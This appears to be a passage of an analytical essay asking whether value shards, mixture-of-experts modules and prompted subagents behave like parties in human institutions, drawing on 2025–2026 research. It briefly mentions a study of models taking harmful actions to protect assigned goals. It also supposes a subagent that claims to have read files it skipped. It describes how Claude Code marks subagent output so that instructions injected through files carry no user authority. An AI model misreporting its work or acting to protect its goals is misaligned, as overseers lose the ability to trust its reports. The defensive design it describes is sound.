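Developers train models to be both helpful and harmless, and these aims conflict when a user requests dangerous information. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), Tanwar and Atanasova trained reward models, which score answers so that another model can learn from the scores. They trained some for helpfulness, some for harmlessness and some for both. The models trained for both often did worse than those trained for one. Tanwar and Atanasova found neurons that promoted one value and often suppressed the other. But a substantial fraction of neurons served both values, and these had an unusually large influence on the scores.

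Of all the results here, this comes closest to showing two interests in conflict. But the two sides share many of their most influential components, which makes them unlike separate parties to a negotiation. Reward models also only grade answers, so the study doesn't show how the conflict plays out in a model that acts.

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, measured conflicts between values in models that do answer requests. They gave each value, such as honesty or helpfulness, a position on a shared set of internal measurements, and used the difference between two positions to infer which value had priority. This worked fairly well even for pairs of values whose labelled examples they had held back. Across five models, the readings scored 0.69 to 0.81 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The readings were weaker when both values were protective. When Che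 and Wu pushed one model's internal activity along these directions, its trade-offs shifted as intended in all eight pairs tested.

If the network weighs its values against each other in a single calculation, they should share a common scale. Separate parties could also use a common scale, just as three governments can all quote prices in euros, so the finding doesn't rule them out. But the data can be explained without assuming separate parties.

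These priorities may also be unstable. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reviews studies of value conflicts and concludes that models have structured priorities, but that these depend on how researchers elicit them. In one of those studies, the priorities shifted when the format changed from multiple choice to open-ended answers. A party to a negotiation that wants 5 weeks of paid holiday should want the same in either format.

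### A shared workspace

The debate about private world models now also has some evidence from language models. In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026). The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain has many specialised processors working separately, and that a thought becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that they can all read from.

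Gurnee and colleagues worked out, for each word in a model's vocabulary, which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to say that word at some later point. Only about 25 of these patterns are meaningfully active at any moment, and together they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity. Changing them can still change the model's answers. Asked to think of a sport and name it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Soccer", but when the researchers swapped the soccer pattern for the rugby one, it answered "Rugby". When they swapped only the part of a concept's representation inside the workspace formed by these patterns, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping only the rest, which makes up about 93 per cent of the representation, had the same result in 5 per cent of trials.

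Information would be hard to hide between shards that all read from and write to one workspace. But most of the model's activity stays outside the workspace. In one test, the model correctly continued a sentence that needed an adjective, although the word "adjective" never appeared in the workspace until the researchers asked about the part of speech. So some part of the network was using information that wasn't yet available for the model to report. Nobody has shown that this information belongs to one value and is hidden from another, as private information between shards would require.

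The paper limits its comparison with the brain, reporting no obviously separable processors in the model and only some competition for entry to the workspace. It does report one result that looks like an objection. When the researchers wrote the beginning of a model's answer for it, and made that beginning go against the model's preferences, the word "but" appeared in the workspace. This could be read as a dissenting shard, or at least as easily as one model registering that the text was unlike what it would have written.

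### Shards as members of an institution

Of the six conditions, shards come closest to meeting the one that requires an aim of their own. The mouse heads for two different places, and helpfulness and harmlessness push a score in opposite directions. But the evidence for distinct targets and tendencies is stronger than the evidence for preferences that stay the same across situations. It is possible but unproven that shards have private information. Their independence looks doubtful because they are part of the same network, and Tanwar and Atanasova found that two values can share many neurons.

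No shard has the power to veto an action. A veto player can keep the existing law in place by withholding consent, but a network has no equivalent default. The mouse has to do something at every step, and a language model has to produce a next token, whether or not every shard favors the result. When a model refuses a request, the refusal is the output of the whole network. In Udell's law-school case, the other shards prevail because together they outweigh the selfish one, and they could not block it if they were weaker.

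Udell suggests that capable shards might look for a common rule that satisfies each of them, and he thinks people may be doing this when they do moral philosophy. Such a rule would be an agreement, but none of the network experiments found one. A shard could have a stake in the future during training, when its strength can change. After training, the weights stay fixed, so losing one decision doesn't make a shard weaker in later ones.

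This means most findings about coalitions don't apply, including those on deadlock and the extra spending of multi-party cabinets. Principal-agent theory may well apply to a whole network and its developer, but that doesn't show how the network's shards relate to each other.

### One person on several evenings

The psychiatrist George Ainslie spent decades studying why people like Udell's drinker act against their own plans. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), he argues that people discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, meaning that a reward's value drops steeply over a short delay and then more and more slowly. In the simplest version, a reward's present value is its size divided by one plus the delay in days.

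Suppose a drink in the evening is worth 60 to someone and a clear head the next morning is worth 100. A week beforehand, the drink is worth 60/8, or 7.5, and the clear head 100/9, or about 11, so she plans to stay sober. When the evening comes, the drink is worth 60 and the clear head only 50, so she drinks and regrets it in the morning.

Ainslie's remedy is a kind of bargaining between the drinker's successive selves. She faces the same choice every evening and may come to see tonight's as a precedent for the whole week. Counted together, seven drinks starting tonight are worth about 156 to her and seven clear mornings about 172, so a rule against drinking can succeed where a resolution about one evening fails. Ainslie compares her position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating once but both do better if they keep cooperating. If she breaks the rule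 tonight, she has less reason to expect to keep it tomorrow, and so less reason to keep it at all.

An ambivalent person is a better model for a network than a legislature. She has one body and one memory, she has to do something each evening, and which preference she acts on depends on what is in front of her. The analogy also suggests more useful interventions. A drinker can take a route home that avoids the bar, and Mini and colleagues similarly changed where the mouse went by moving the cheese or editing the numbers that tracked it. They had nothing to offer the part of the network that favoured the corner, whereas a prime minister can win over a coalition partner by offering it a ministry.

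Even in people, Ainslie's bargaining is partly a metaphor, because tomorrow's self can't make tonight's self an offer or punish her afterwards. The drinker's rule works because she remembers whether she has kept it and expects to face the same choice again. The maze network computes each move from the current state of the maze, so a trip to the corner sets no precedent. A language model comes slightly closer to the drinker's situation, since an early refusal stays in its context and may influence what it writes later, but a new conversation normally starts without it. Training by reward comes closer still, because what the network does now affects which of its computations the next update will strengthen. To bargain as the drinker does, the network would have to predict that effect and adjust its behaviour, and none of these experiments tested whether it can.

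## Does a mixture-of-experts model contain anything like a committee?

Shards are hard to find because nobody drew boundaries around them, but each expert is a separate block of weights. Researchers can log which experts process each token, so they can check, step by step, whether a group of experts does anything that a committee does.

### One token, four experts

A token reaches a mixture-of-experts layer as a list of numbers called the hidden state, which contains what earlier layers computed about the token and its context. Real models use thousands of numbers, but suppose there are only two, (2, 1), and that the layer has four experts, A to D, and uses two of them for each token.

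The router has a row of numbers for each expert. To get an expert's score, it multiplies each number in the hidden state by the matching number in the row and adds up the results. If A's row is (1, 0), its score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0, or 2. If the rows for B, C and D are (0, 1), (1, −2) and (0, −1), their scores are 1, 0 and −1. The layer selects the two experts with the highest scores, A and B, and leaves C and D idle.

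The router then turns the two scores into weights that add up to 1. It raises e, about 2.72, to the power of each score, which gives 7.39 for A and 2.72 for B, and divides each result by the sum of the two. A's weight is 0.73 and B's is 0.27. In some models the router does this for all four experts before dropping two, which would make the weights 0.64 and 0.24, but it still selects the same two experts.

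Only now do A and B run. Both receive the same hidden state, and each does its own calculation on it. Suppose A's output is (1, 0) and B's is (0, 2). The output of the layer is then

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x) = 0.73 × (1, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2) = (0.73, 0.54),

where x is the hidden state, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight. The network adds y to the hidden state, which becomes (2.73, 1.54), and passes it on to the next layer, which has a router and experts of its own. (The example leaves out a step that rescales the numbers.) Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 48 such layers with 128 experts each and uses eight per layer, so 384 of its 6,144 experts work on every token.

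The order of these steps rules out most of what a committee does. The router fixes the weights before any expert computes anything, so A's weight would still be 0.73 if its output were (−50, 0). A does not receive B's output, C cannot affect whether it is selected, and no later step in the layer changes the selection.

The nearest thing to a refusal is an output close to zero. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, point out that the router can select an expert that then contributes almost nothing. A veto would have to leave the hidden state at (2, 1), but if A's output were (0, 0), the layer would still add B's share, (0, 0.54). To stop that, A would have to cancel B's output exactly, without any information about it.

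The weights in real models are usually spread more widely than in this example. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, a 2026 paper on three models that process both images and text, reports that the top-ranked expert never averaged more than half the weight. Even the lowest-ranked selected expert kept a noticeable share.

### Why busy experts get busier

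Experts don't have separate goals in training. The training program calculates the loss, which measures how wrong the whole model's prediction of the next token was. It then adjusts the weights that contributed to the prediction, including those of the router and the selected experts, to reduce the loss. C and D didn't process the token, so its prediction error doesn't change their weights.

This can create a feedback loop. Suppose the router happens to send slightly more tokens to A early in training. A then receives more adjustments and becomes more useful, so the training program can reduce the loss by raising A's scores, which brings A still more tokens. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) explain in *RouterInterp* that unless engineers intervene, models tend to use only a few experts and leave the rest undertrained.

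Engineers usually add a load-balancing term to the loss, which penalises uneven use of the experts. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, also from 2026, uses a simple version, the sum of the squared differences between each expert's average share of the routing weight and an equal share. With four experts, an equal share is 0.25. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.27, while shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.03. Training minimises the prediction error and the penalty together, so it can make predictions slightly worse in return for more even use.

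The penalty also affects which features of a token matter to the router. The tokens in a text share many features, which tend to push them all towards the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) show in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that, under simplifying assumptions, the penalty is close to its minimum only if these shared features raise every expert's score by about the same amount. Adding 5 to every score in the example gives 7, 6, 5 and 4, but the layer still selects A and B with the same weights. The router therefore learns to sort tokens by their differences. The researchers found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model trained with such a penalty, but not in a model that balances its experts by another method.

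Expert A's growth doesn't imply ambition, as the growth of a government office's work and resources might. Niskanen's bureau chief wants a larger budget because salary and patronage rise with it, but Expert A has nothing that corresponds to a salary. Its growth reinforces itself, as a path across a lawn does when people walk where the grass is already worn. The training program changes A's weights to reduce the loss of the whole model, and it would cut A's share just as readily if that reduced the loss more.

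The remedy also works differently. A bureau chief who faces a spending cap may move the spending to another account. An expert can't respond this way, because its calculation doesn't include its share of the tokens.

### A standing committee?

In January 2026, Wang, Xu and colleagues argued in *The Illusion of Specialization* that a small "Standing Committee" of experts in a mixture-of-experts model does most of the processing on every subject. This contradicts the common belief that such a model has one expert for biology and another for law. They studied OLMoE-1B-7B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B using MMLU, a multiple-choice test whose 57 subjects they sorted into nine groups, such as physics, the humanities, and business and law.

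For each layer, the researchers found the experts with the highest average weight in each subject group. They then compared the groups in pairs, dividing the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of eight with seven in common would score 7/9, or 0.78. The average was about 0.87 in all three models, so two groups typically shared more than nine-tenths of their leading experts. Two lists of eight picked at random from 64 would share one expert on average.

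To count as a committee member, an expert had to be among the leaders in at least eight of the nine groups and have a favourable combination of high rank and consistency. Committees had one to five members per layer. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts took 70.5 per cent of the weight. In seven of OLMoE's 16 layers, the committee was a single expert with between 14 and 22 per cent of the weight.

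These shares are less striking than they look. DeepSeek-V2-Lite selects six experts per token, so with an equal split, four experts that were always selected would get 67 per cent between them. OLMoE selects eight, so one that was always selected would get 12.5 per cent.

The same goes for the paper's Gini coefficients, which measure inequality on a scale from 0, where all experts have equal shares, to nearly 1, where one expert has the whole share. The three models scored 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95. But a model that always used the same experts, with equal weights, would score 0.88, 0.91 or 0.94, depending on how many of its experts it selects. The coefficients therefore mostly repeat the finding that the same experts keep reappearing, and don't show that some of the selected experts dominate the others.

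A more serious problem is that the team recorded the routing at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts normally end the same way, with something like "Answer:", and the model must then produce a letter whether the question is about chemistry or law. The router computes its scores from the hidden state alone, so it sends tokens with similar hidden states to similar experts.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that shared syntax in the test questions may partly explain the committee. They also found that a model can use nearly the same experts while reading unrelated prompts, but different experts for each once it starts writing. In gpt-oss-20b, they compared the experts used for the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a passage about computer code. The first layer used many of the same experts for both, but the overlap was smaller in later layers.

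So measuring at the last token probably inflates the overlap. Because engineers train such models to spread tokens evenly, it would also be odd for four of 64 experts to take two-thirds of the weight on all text. Such concentration is much more plausible at a single position in one kind of prompt.

Wang, Xu and colleagues tried a second dataset, 1,000 samples of ordinary web text in ten languages. They again found committees of one to four experts, with between 12 and 66 per cent of the weight, and conclude that the committee isn't an artefact of the multiple-choice format. But they tested only DeepSeek-V2-Lite, grouped the texts by language instead of subject and didn't report an overlap figure.

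The paper does list the committee members for both datasets in 14 layers, so they can be compared. Of the 32 experts on the multiple-choice committees, only eight are also on the web-text committees. Chance would produce an overlap of about one, so a few experts do seem to be widely useful. But most members changed with the kind of text, which one would not expect of a standing committee.

The team also switched off the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of correct answers fell from 39 per cent to between 3 and 19 per cent, and the model gave no answer to at least a third of the questions. These experts clearly matter for answering. But the team acknowledges that it didn't compare this with switching off random experts or equally busy ones, so the result doesn't show that the committee matters as a group.

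### What a single expert does

Herbst and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that experts are highly specialised. In the first part of their study, they looked for 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and features of computer code, inside 12 models, some with experts and some without. They tested how well a single neuron (one number within a block's calculation) indicated whether a token was an example of a concept. Neurons inside experts did this better than neurons in ordinary feed-forward blocks. However, the search covered every expert in every layer and kept the best result, so the mixture-of-experts models had many more chances to produce a good one.

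The second part covers whole experts in three models. For each expert, the researchers collected the 20 passages in which it added most to the hidden state. Another language model used these to write a one-sentence description of what the expert does. A separate run then used the description to distinguish passages in which that expert was active from passages in which others were. Most descriptions scored above 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

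The descriptions are often narrow. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics, and another completes chemical terms such as "glutamine". An expert in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran. A few experts are closer to the popular idea of one, such as an expert that works mostly on patents and legal documents.

The researchers also wrote new sentences to test the descriptions. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, they expected a certain expert to activate at the second "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases the expert was among the eight in its layer that most promoted the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it inactive 80 per cent of the time, close to the 87.5 per cent expected for an average expert in OLMoE.

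The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, since neither found that experts generally correspond to subjects. An expert that handles the word "and" will be active in both physics and law, so it can have a narrow task and still appear in every subject group. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that words such as "the", "in" and "which" went to committee members, while technical terms were spread over many experts. They call the committee a reasoning controller, but this evidence would fit a set of narrow operators just as well. The committee members also can't control the other experts in their layer, because the router selects all of them before they run.

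They disagree about how much one expert does. If a few experts took most of the weight on every token, they would have to be generalists, rather than each having one narrow task. The disagreement is partly hard to resolve because of measurement. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), in its review of earlier work, describes specialisation as hard to measure in models trained on real text, and the existing measures as hard to interpret.

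Lasy and colleagues offer an explanation that fits most of this evidence. For each expert, they used a sparse autoencoder to find the 20 features of the model's activity that best predicted when the router would select it. They then sorted the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. If each expert had a single subject, its 20 features would all fall in one cluster, and if features were assigned at random, they would be spread across about 17 clusters. The average was 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. An expert therefore seems to handle a collection of small tasks that are mostly unrelated but share some themes.

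This arrangement may suit a network because features that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Load balancing also encourages it, because the penalty pushes the router to spread tokens over all the experts even when a small batch of training text is mostly about one topic. The arrangement would also explain why the descriptions in *The Expert Strikes Back* work so well on the passages where an expert is most active, since those passages could all come from one of the expert's tasks. When Lasy and colleagues used descriptions to predict which tokens an expert would process, even their improved method scored only 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b.

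### "Committee", "coalition" and "bargaining"

*The Illusion of Specialization* uses "committee" and "coalition" to describe statistics about how experts are used. An expert counts as a member if it has a high average rank in nearly every subject group. Two members may never process the same token, and nothing in the routing data corresponds to the agreements, aims and expected gains that hold a political coalition together. Some texts go further than this paper and group experts with prompted agents.

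Bargaining terms can help in designing a calculation even when nobody is bargaining. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) combines the weights of several experts into one by treating the experts as players in a bargaining game devised by John Nash. In this game, the players choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over having no agreement. The paper defines each expert's utility so that it rises as the merged weights move from a common starting point towards that expert's own.

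Suppose one expert differs from the starting point by (1, 0) and another by (0, 2). A simple average moves the merged weights by (0.5, 1), so the second expert has twice as much influence because it is further away. The Nash solution moves the weights equally in both directions. Nguyen and colleagues report that this method consistently did better than competing ones, which is a good reason to use it. But the experts can't consent to the merge. The utility functions are part of the merging method, much as the committee members in *Why Subagents?* are part of a mathematical description.

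### Knowledge without secrets

Of the six conditions, experts have the best claim to private information. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, asked two models obscure factual questions in up to 42 languages. The models often answered correctly in some languages but not in others. For each question, the researchers looked for experts that were more active when the answer was right, and excluded those that were active on many questions.

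The researchers then switched off these experts, about 20 of roughly 6,000, and repeated the questions. GLM-4.5-Air now gave wrong answers to 48 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and Qwen3 to 35.5 per cent. Switching off the same number of random experts caused errors in only 4 to 5 per cent, and switching off the experts for a different question caused errors in about 7 per cent. So a few experts can be necessary for one fact and make little difference to others.

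An expert can't withhold information the way a bureau can hide its costs from the legislature, because the network adds the expert's output to a hidden state that all later layers use. It's also unclear whether these experts hold the facts on their own. When Bandarkar and colleagues made the router select them more often, it didn't help the models answer. They think the experts depend on information from earlier layers. Some wrong answers also became right when experts were turned off, which suggests that the models have other ways to retrieve the same fact.

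The remaining conditions fail more clearly. An expert has a function, such as closing brackets, but training adjusts it to reduce the same loss as the rest of the model. It can't make an agreement with another expert in its layer, since neither receives anything from the other. Its output influences later layers and, through them, the processing of later tokens, but the expert doesn't compute those effects. Experts have separate weights, which gives them a little independence, but one router selects them, and those it selects all work on the same hidden state.

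Findings about vetoes, budgets and coalition spending therefore don't apply to experts. Even principal-agent theory, which needs only an aim and private information, doesn't fit the relation between a router and an expert. An expert may produce a bad result without having an aim, as a calculator with a faulty key does.

### Experts that belong to different people

The case is less simple when the experts come from different organisations. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) developed *FlexOlmo* for groups, such as hospitals or publishers, that want to contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. Each data owner starts with a copy of the same public model and trains a new expert on its own data alongside the public expert, whose weights stay fixed. This keeps the new experts compatible, although they have never run together. Each owner also trains a row for the router, and stacking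 the rows produces a complete router without joint training.

The researchers tested this with seven collections, including news, mathematics and Reddit posts, which they assembled themselves as stand-ins for data held by outside owners. The combined model averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed its performance on other tasks.

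| Condition | Expert in an ordinary model | Separately trained expert | Owner of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aim of its own | No | No, although its training used only one owner's data | Yes |
| Private information | It may be needed for certain facts, but can't conceal them | The same | Yes, the data |
| Power to refuse | No | No | Yes, by not contributing |
| Ability to make agreements | No | No | Yes |
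| A stake in the future | No | No | Yes |
| Independence | Very little | More, because it trained apart from the others | Usually |

Training an expert separately gives it a different history from the others and makes it easy to remove, but doesn't give it any interest in whether it is removed. The owner may care a great deal, for instance because a licence has expired. But once the owner has supplied the weights, they depend on whoever runs the model to remove them.

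Findings about human institutions could apply to the experts' owners. A news publisher whose expert nobody can replace can demand good terms from people who want the model to write news. If other experts could do the same work, the publisher would be more like a surplus party in a coalition, whose partners don't need its votes.

Data owners are also concerned about privacy. To test how much of their data could leak, Shi and colleagues gave the model the opening words of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and checked whether it would complete them. They could extract 0.7 per cent of the documents from the model with the mathematics expert, compared with 0.1 per cent from the public model. The router can also leak information, because each owner's row starts as an average of its private data. *MetaMoE* (2026) proposes mixing this average with one from public data, so that outsiders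 can't work out the private part unless they know how much private data there was.

If an operator paid each expert's owner for every token in proportion to the expert's weight, the owners could have a reason to interfere with the routing. In the example with four experts, B's owner could triple B's row in the router, from (0, 1) to (0, 3). B's score would rise from 1 to 3 and its weight from 0.27 to 0.73, even though its output was no better. This would be a principal-agent problem between the operator and the owner. The operator could instead test the model with and without B, as Shi and colleagues did with the news expert, and pay for the difference in quality.

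## What separates one prompted instance of a model from another?

Unlike an expert module, a prompted instance can read instructions, use tools, write to other instances and criticize their output. Two instances may run on the same weights, even when one is criticizing the other. Any difference between them must then come from something other than the weights, usually the text and tools that a program gave each one.

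### One delegation, step by step

Suppose a Claude Code user reports that an online shop charges some customers sales tax twice. The orchestrator, here the instance the user is talking to, can search the shop's code itself or have a subagent do it. The orchestrator's context includes a short description of each available subagent, and it delegates when one fits the task.

The orchestrator then writes a task message, such as "Find every place where the code calculates sales tax and list the files," even if the user has asked for a particular subagent by name. According to Anthropic's documentation, the new instance normally starts with this message, the subagent's standing instructions, some details about the working folder, and the project's instruction files. If the user mentioned an hour ago that one folder is out of date, the subagent will probably search that folder anyway unless the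 orchestrator repeats the warning.

The scaffold also determines what the instance can do. By default, a subagent inherits the orchestrator's permission settings and most of its tools. When a tool call needs permission, Claude Code asks the user, and a message from another instance never counts as the user's approval.

The subagent runs a search, reads the result and decides what to search for next. After reading forty files, it reports that the code adds tax in the shopping basket and again at the checkout. Claude Code passes this report to the orchestrator, marked as a subagent's output, with a note that any instructions in it do not carry the user's authority. It adds the note because the subagent may have read a file or web page containing instructions aimed at the orchestrator.

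After the run ends, the scaffold keeps the transcript for 30 days by default. The orchestrator can resume most subagents with their full history. If it delegates a similar task without resuming the first subagent, Claude Code starts a new instance without the first one's history. A fork is an exception because it starts with a copy of the whole conversation, so it differs from its parent only in what happens after the copy.

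In Claude Code, subagents can start subagents of their own, within limits that have changed several times. Anthropic (2026) first allowed this in June, down to five levels. A July update, covered in Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026), switched it off by default and capped the number of subagents running at once at 20. By default, subagents can now go three levels below the main conversation, and the cap is still 20. Users can change both limits. At the bottom level, the scaffold withholds the tool for starting subagents, so an instance there must do its work itself. When a limit changes, Claude Code applies it the next time an instance tries to start a subagent.

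### What the extra instances add

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that relies on many such delegations. A lead instance plans the research and saves its plan outside its context, because the scaffold cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. The lead instance then starts several subagents, which search the web in parallel and report back. If their findings leave gaps, it starts more. At the end, another instance adds the citations.

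The system, with Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, outperformed Opus 4 working alone by 90.2 per cent on Anthropic's internal test. These models are now old, and the two sides didn't have equal resources. Agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance.

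The gain may therefore come largely from reading more, which separate contexts make possible. A human committee can also benefit from its members' different views of a question, but these figures don't show that the research system benefited this way.

Early failures in Anthropic's system seem to have come from vague instructions and poor coordination rather than rivalry between subagents. When the lead agent wrote only "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The subagents couldn't coordinate with each other, and the lead couldn't redirect them while they ran. Anthropic responded mainly by writing better prompts, with a clear objective and boundaries for each subagent. It also added rules for how many subagents to use, because early versions had started as many as 50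 for simple questions.

### Same weights, different contexts

According to *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models manage subagents, an orchestrator creates a subagent by specifying a role, an underlying model, a set of tools and a context. Two instances can match on all four and still write different things, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. Anthropic found that its research agents behaved differently from run to run even with identical prompts. Disagreement between two instances is therefore weak evidence that they have different aims, since two instances given the same prompt might also disagree.

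Instances that share weights also share tendencies. Anthropic's testers noticed that its early research agents consistently chose websites written to rank highly in search engines over better sources, such as academic papers. More instances with the same prompt would probably have made the same mistake, but adding advice about sources to the prompts helped.

Instances with different contexts can disagree even when they are trying to do the same thing. If one subagent has read only the shopping-basket code and another only the checkout code, each may blame a different file for a bug that charges tax twice. They can settle this by sharing what they found. But an instance told to keep the checkout fast and another told to make it as secure as possible may still disagree after both have read every file. To find out whether instances have different aims, someone could start by giving them the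 same information to see whether they still disagree.

Even a role may not distinguish one instance from another for long. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, the scaffold changes an agent's instructions and tools with each assignment. An agent that has finished browsing the web keeps its history and becomes a reviewer when it is next idle. That history makes it the same agent through these changes. Its habits as a reviewer could come from the new instructions or from what it read earlier.

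### Where separate aims could come from

The simplest way to give instances separate aims is to prompt them differently. In an example from Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a user asks for three instances to consider a design, one of them as devil's advocate. That instance should argue against the design even if its weights would otherwise lead it to approve. Someone else writes its aim and can replace it, and anyone can read the aim in the prompt.

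Instances that run on different models could also have different aims, because each developer trains its own model. *SwarmResearch* (2026) combined an orchestrator running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with subagents running on MiniMax-M2.5, a model from a Chinese company. It used a different model for the orchestrator because MiniMax-M2.5 did poorly at that job, which was to choose the earlier solution that each subagent would build on. Two models may well have different tendencies, but their aims are not necessarily incompatible.

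Two instances can also have different aims because they act for different principals. If one person's agent is buying a used car and another person's agent is selling it, the first should try to lower the price and the second to raise it, even if both run on the same weights. A chess program that learns by playing itself shows that this is possible, because one set of weights chooses the moves for both sides and each side still plays to win.

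Training can produce separate aims if it rewards instances separately. Suppose one search instance finds a clue relevant to another's topic, and sharing it would lose the first instance 1 point and gain the second 3. Training would teach the first instance to withhold the clue if it scored each instance on its own points, but to share it if it scored them on their total, which rises by 2. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, tagged 84 works on or related to training such teams. Ten used rewards shared by the team, fifteen used a hybrid, and four used individual rewards. Zhang chose the works by hand, so these numbers don't describe the whole field, but they suggest that researchers more often train instances to work together than to compete.

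### Prompted teams and trained teams

In a prompted team, a person or an orchestrator writes instructions telling each instance how to work with the others. In a jointly trained team, the instances would learn this by practising together. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (August 2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, predicted that training would replace elaborate prompts, much as it had removed the need to tell models to think step by step. Epoch AI expected major announcements within a year or two. It argued that an orchestrator able to see the task could choose the number and type of subagents better than an engineer writing rules in advance.

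Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, partly confirms the prediction. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes an "agent swarm" whose orchestrator learned through reinforcement learning when to start subagents and what to give them. The subagents ran on copies of the model from an earlier stage of training, which stayed fixed while the orchestrator learned. The training program treated their reports like any other information the orchestrator received.

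Moonshot AI chose this design partly because it is hard to tell which subagents to reward. If one of ten subagents misreads a table, the final answer may be wrong even though the other nine did their work correctly. Penalising all ten would discourage the nine from working correctly. The company also found joint training unstable.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

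The last part, r_perf, measures how well the orchestrator completes the whole task. Used alone, it could leave training stuck with an orchestrator that does everything itself, so r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents. The orchestrator could then score well by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards it for subtasks that subagents complete. The weights on these two added rewards, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, until only r_perf counts. An orchestrator that kept earning r_parallel would have an incentive to keep adding subagents, much as Niskanen's bureau chief has an incentive to enlarge the bureau's budget.

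Moonshot AI also limited the time a task could take, measured in "critical steps". The count for each stage is the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes 1 step and three subagents take 10, 12 and 40, the stage counts as 41 critical steps. Splitting the longest job into two jobs of 20 steps reduces the count to 21. Adding ten more subagents with short jobs wouldn't reduce it further.

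The swarm scored 78.4 per cent on BrowseComp, compared with 60.6 per cent for a single instance. Most of the gap closed when the single instance discarded old material as its context filled up. It then scored 74.9 per cent, 3.5 points behind the swarm. The report describes the swarm as a way of managing context. On another search test, the swarm also reached the same performance as a single instance in a third of the time or less, and in some cases in less than a quarter.

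Other teams are only partly trained too. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes AgentFlow, which has a planner, a tool user, a checker and a writer. Its developers trained only the planner. Zhang calls Kimi the clearest public example of trained orchestration and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train their coding products, Codex and Claude Code, to coordinate. So Epoch AI was right that companies would start training models to coordinate, but in Kimi, the best-documented case, this training changes the orchestrator and leaves the subagents' weights unchanged. It therefore can't give the subagents a new aim that conflicts with the orchestrator's.

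### Four designs

"Instance" can mean a run that lasts thirty seconds or an agent that manages a company's advertising for a year. The six conditions give very different results for the four designs below.

| Condition | Short-lived helper | Required reviewer | Long-lived agent with memory and a budget | Agents serving different owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An aim of its own | Mostly the task it was given | The standard it was told to apply | A continuing task that may compete with others | Its owner's |
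| Private information | What it has read | Little, if others can read the same work | Its records | Its owner's plans and limits |
| Power to refuse | Little, because it is replaceable | Yes, if nobody can get round it | Yes, if others need its work or money | Yes, if the owner allows it |
| Ability to make agreements | No | Rarely | Yes, if it records them and can keep them | Yes, with the owner's authority |
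| A stake in the future | No | No | Possible | Through the owner |
| Independence | Little | More with a different model | Some | More, but they may share a model |

The subagent that searched for the sales-tax bug is a short-lived helper. Its private information is what it found in those forty files, but if it declines the task, the orchestrator can start another instance or do the search itself. It has no partners to bargain with, and none of its goals depend on what happens after its report, so findings about coalitions barely apply to it.

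The helper fits delegation much better. If it reads five of forty files and reports on all of them, the orchestrator is like the car owner who can't tell whether the mechanic's expensive repair was necessary. A tendency from training to finish quickly would be enough to cause this problem, as would a badly written task message, even if the helper has no grand plans. One standard remedy, promising more work next month, is unlikely to affect what a helper does today, but the orchestrator can still check the work by asking the helper to name the files it read and then opening a few of them.

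A reviewer has a real veto only if the program enforces it. *ArcticSwarm* sets minimum numbers of reviews, and its scaffold withholds the tool that sends the final report until the work has passed certain checks. By default, then, no report is sent, whereas a network of shards has no default outcome. But requiring a review is weaker than requiring the reviewer's approval.

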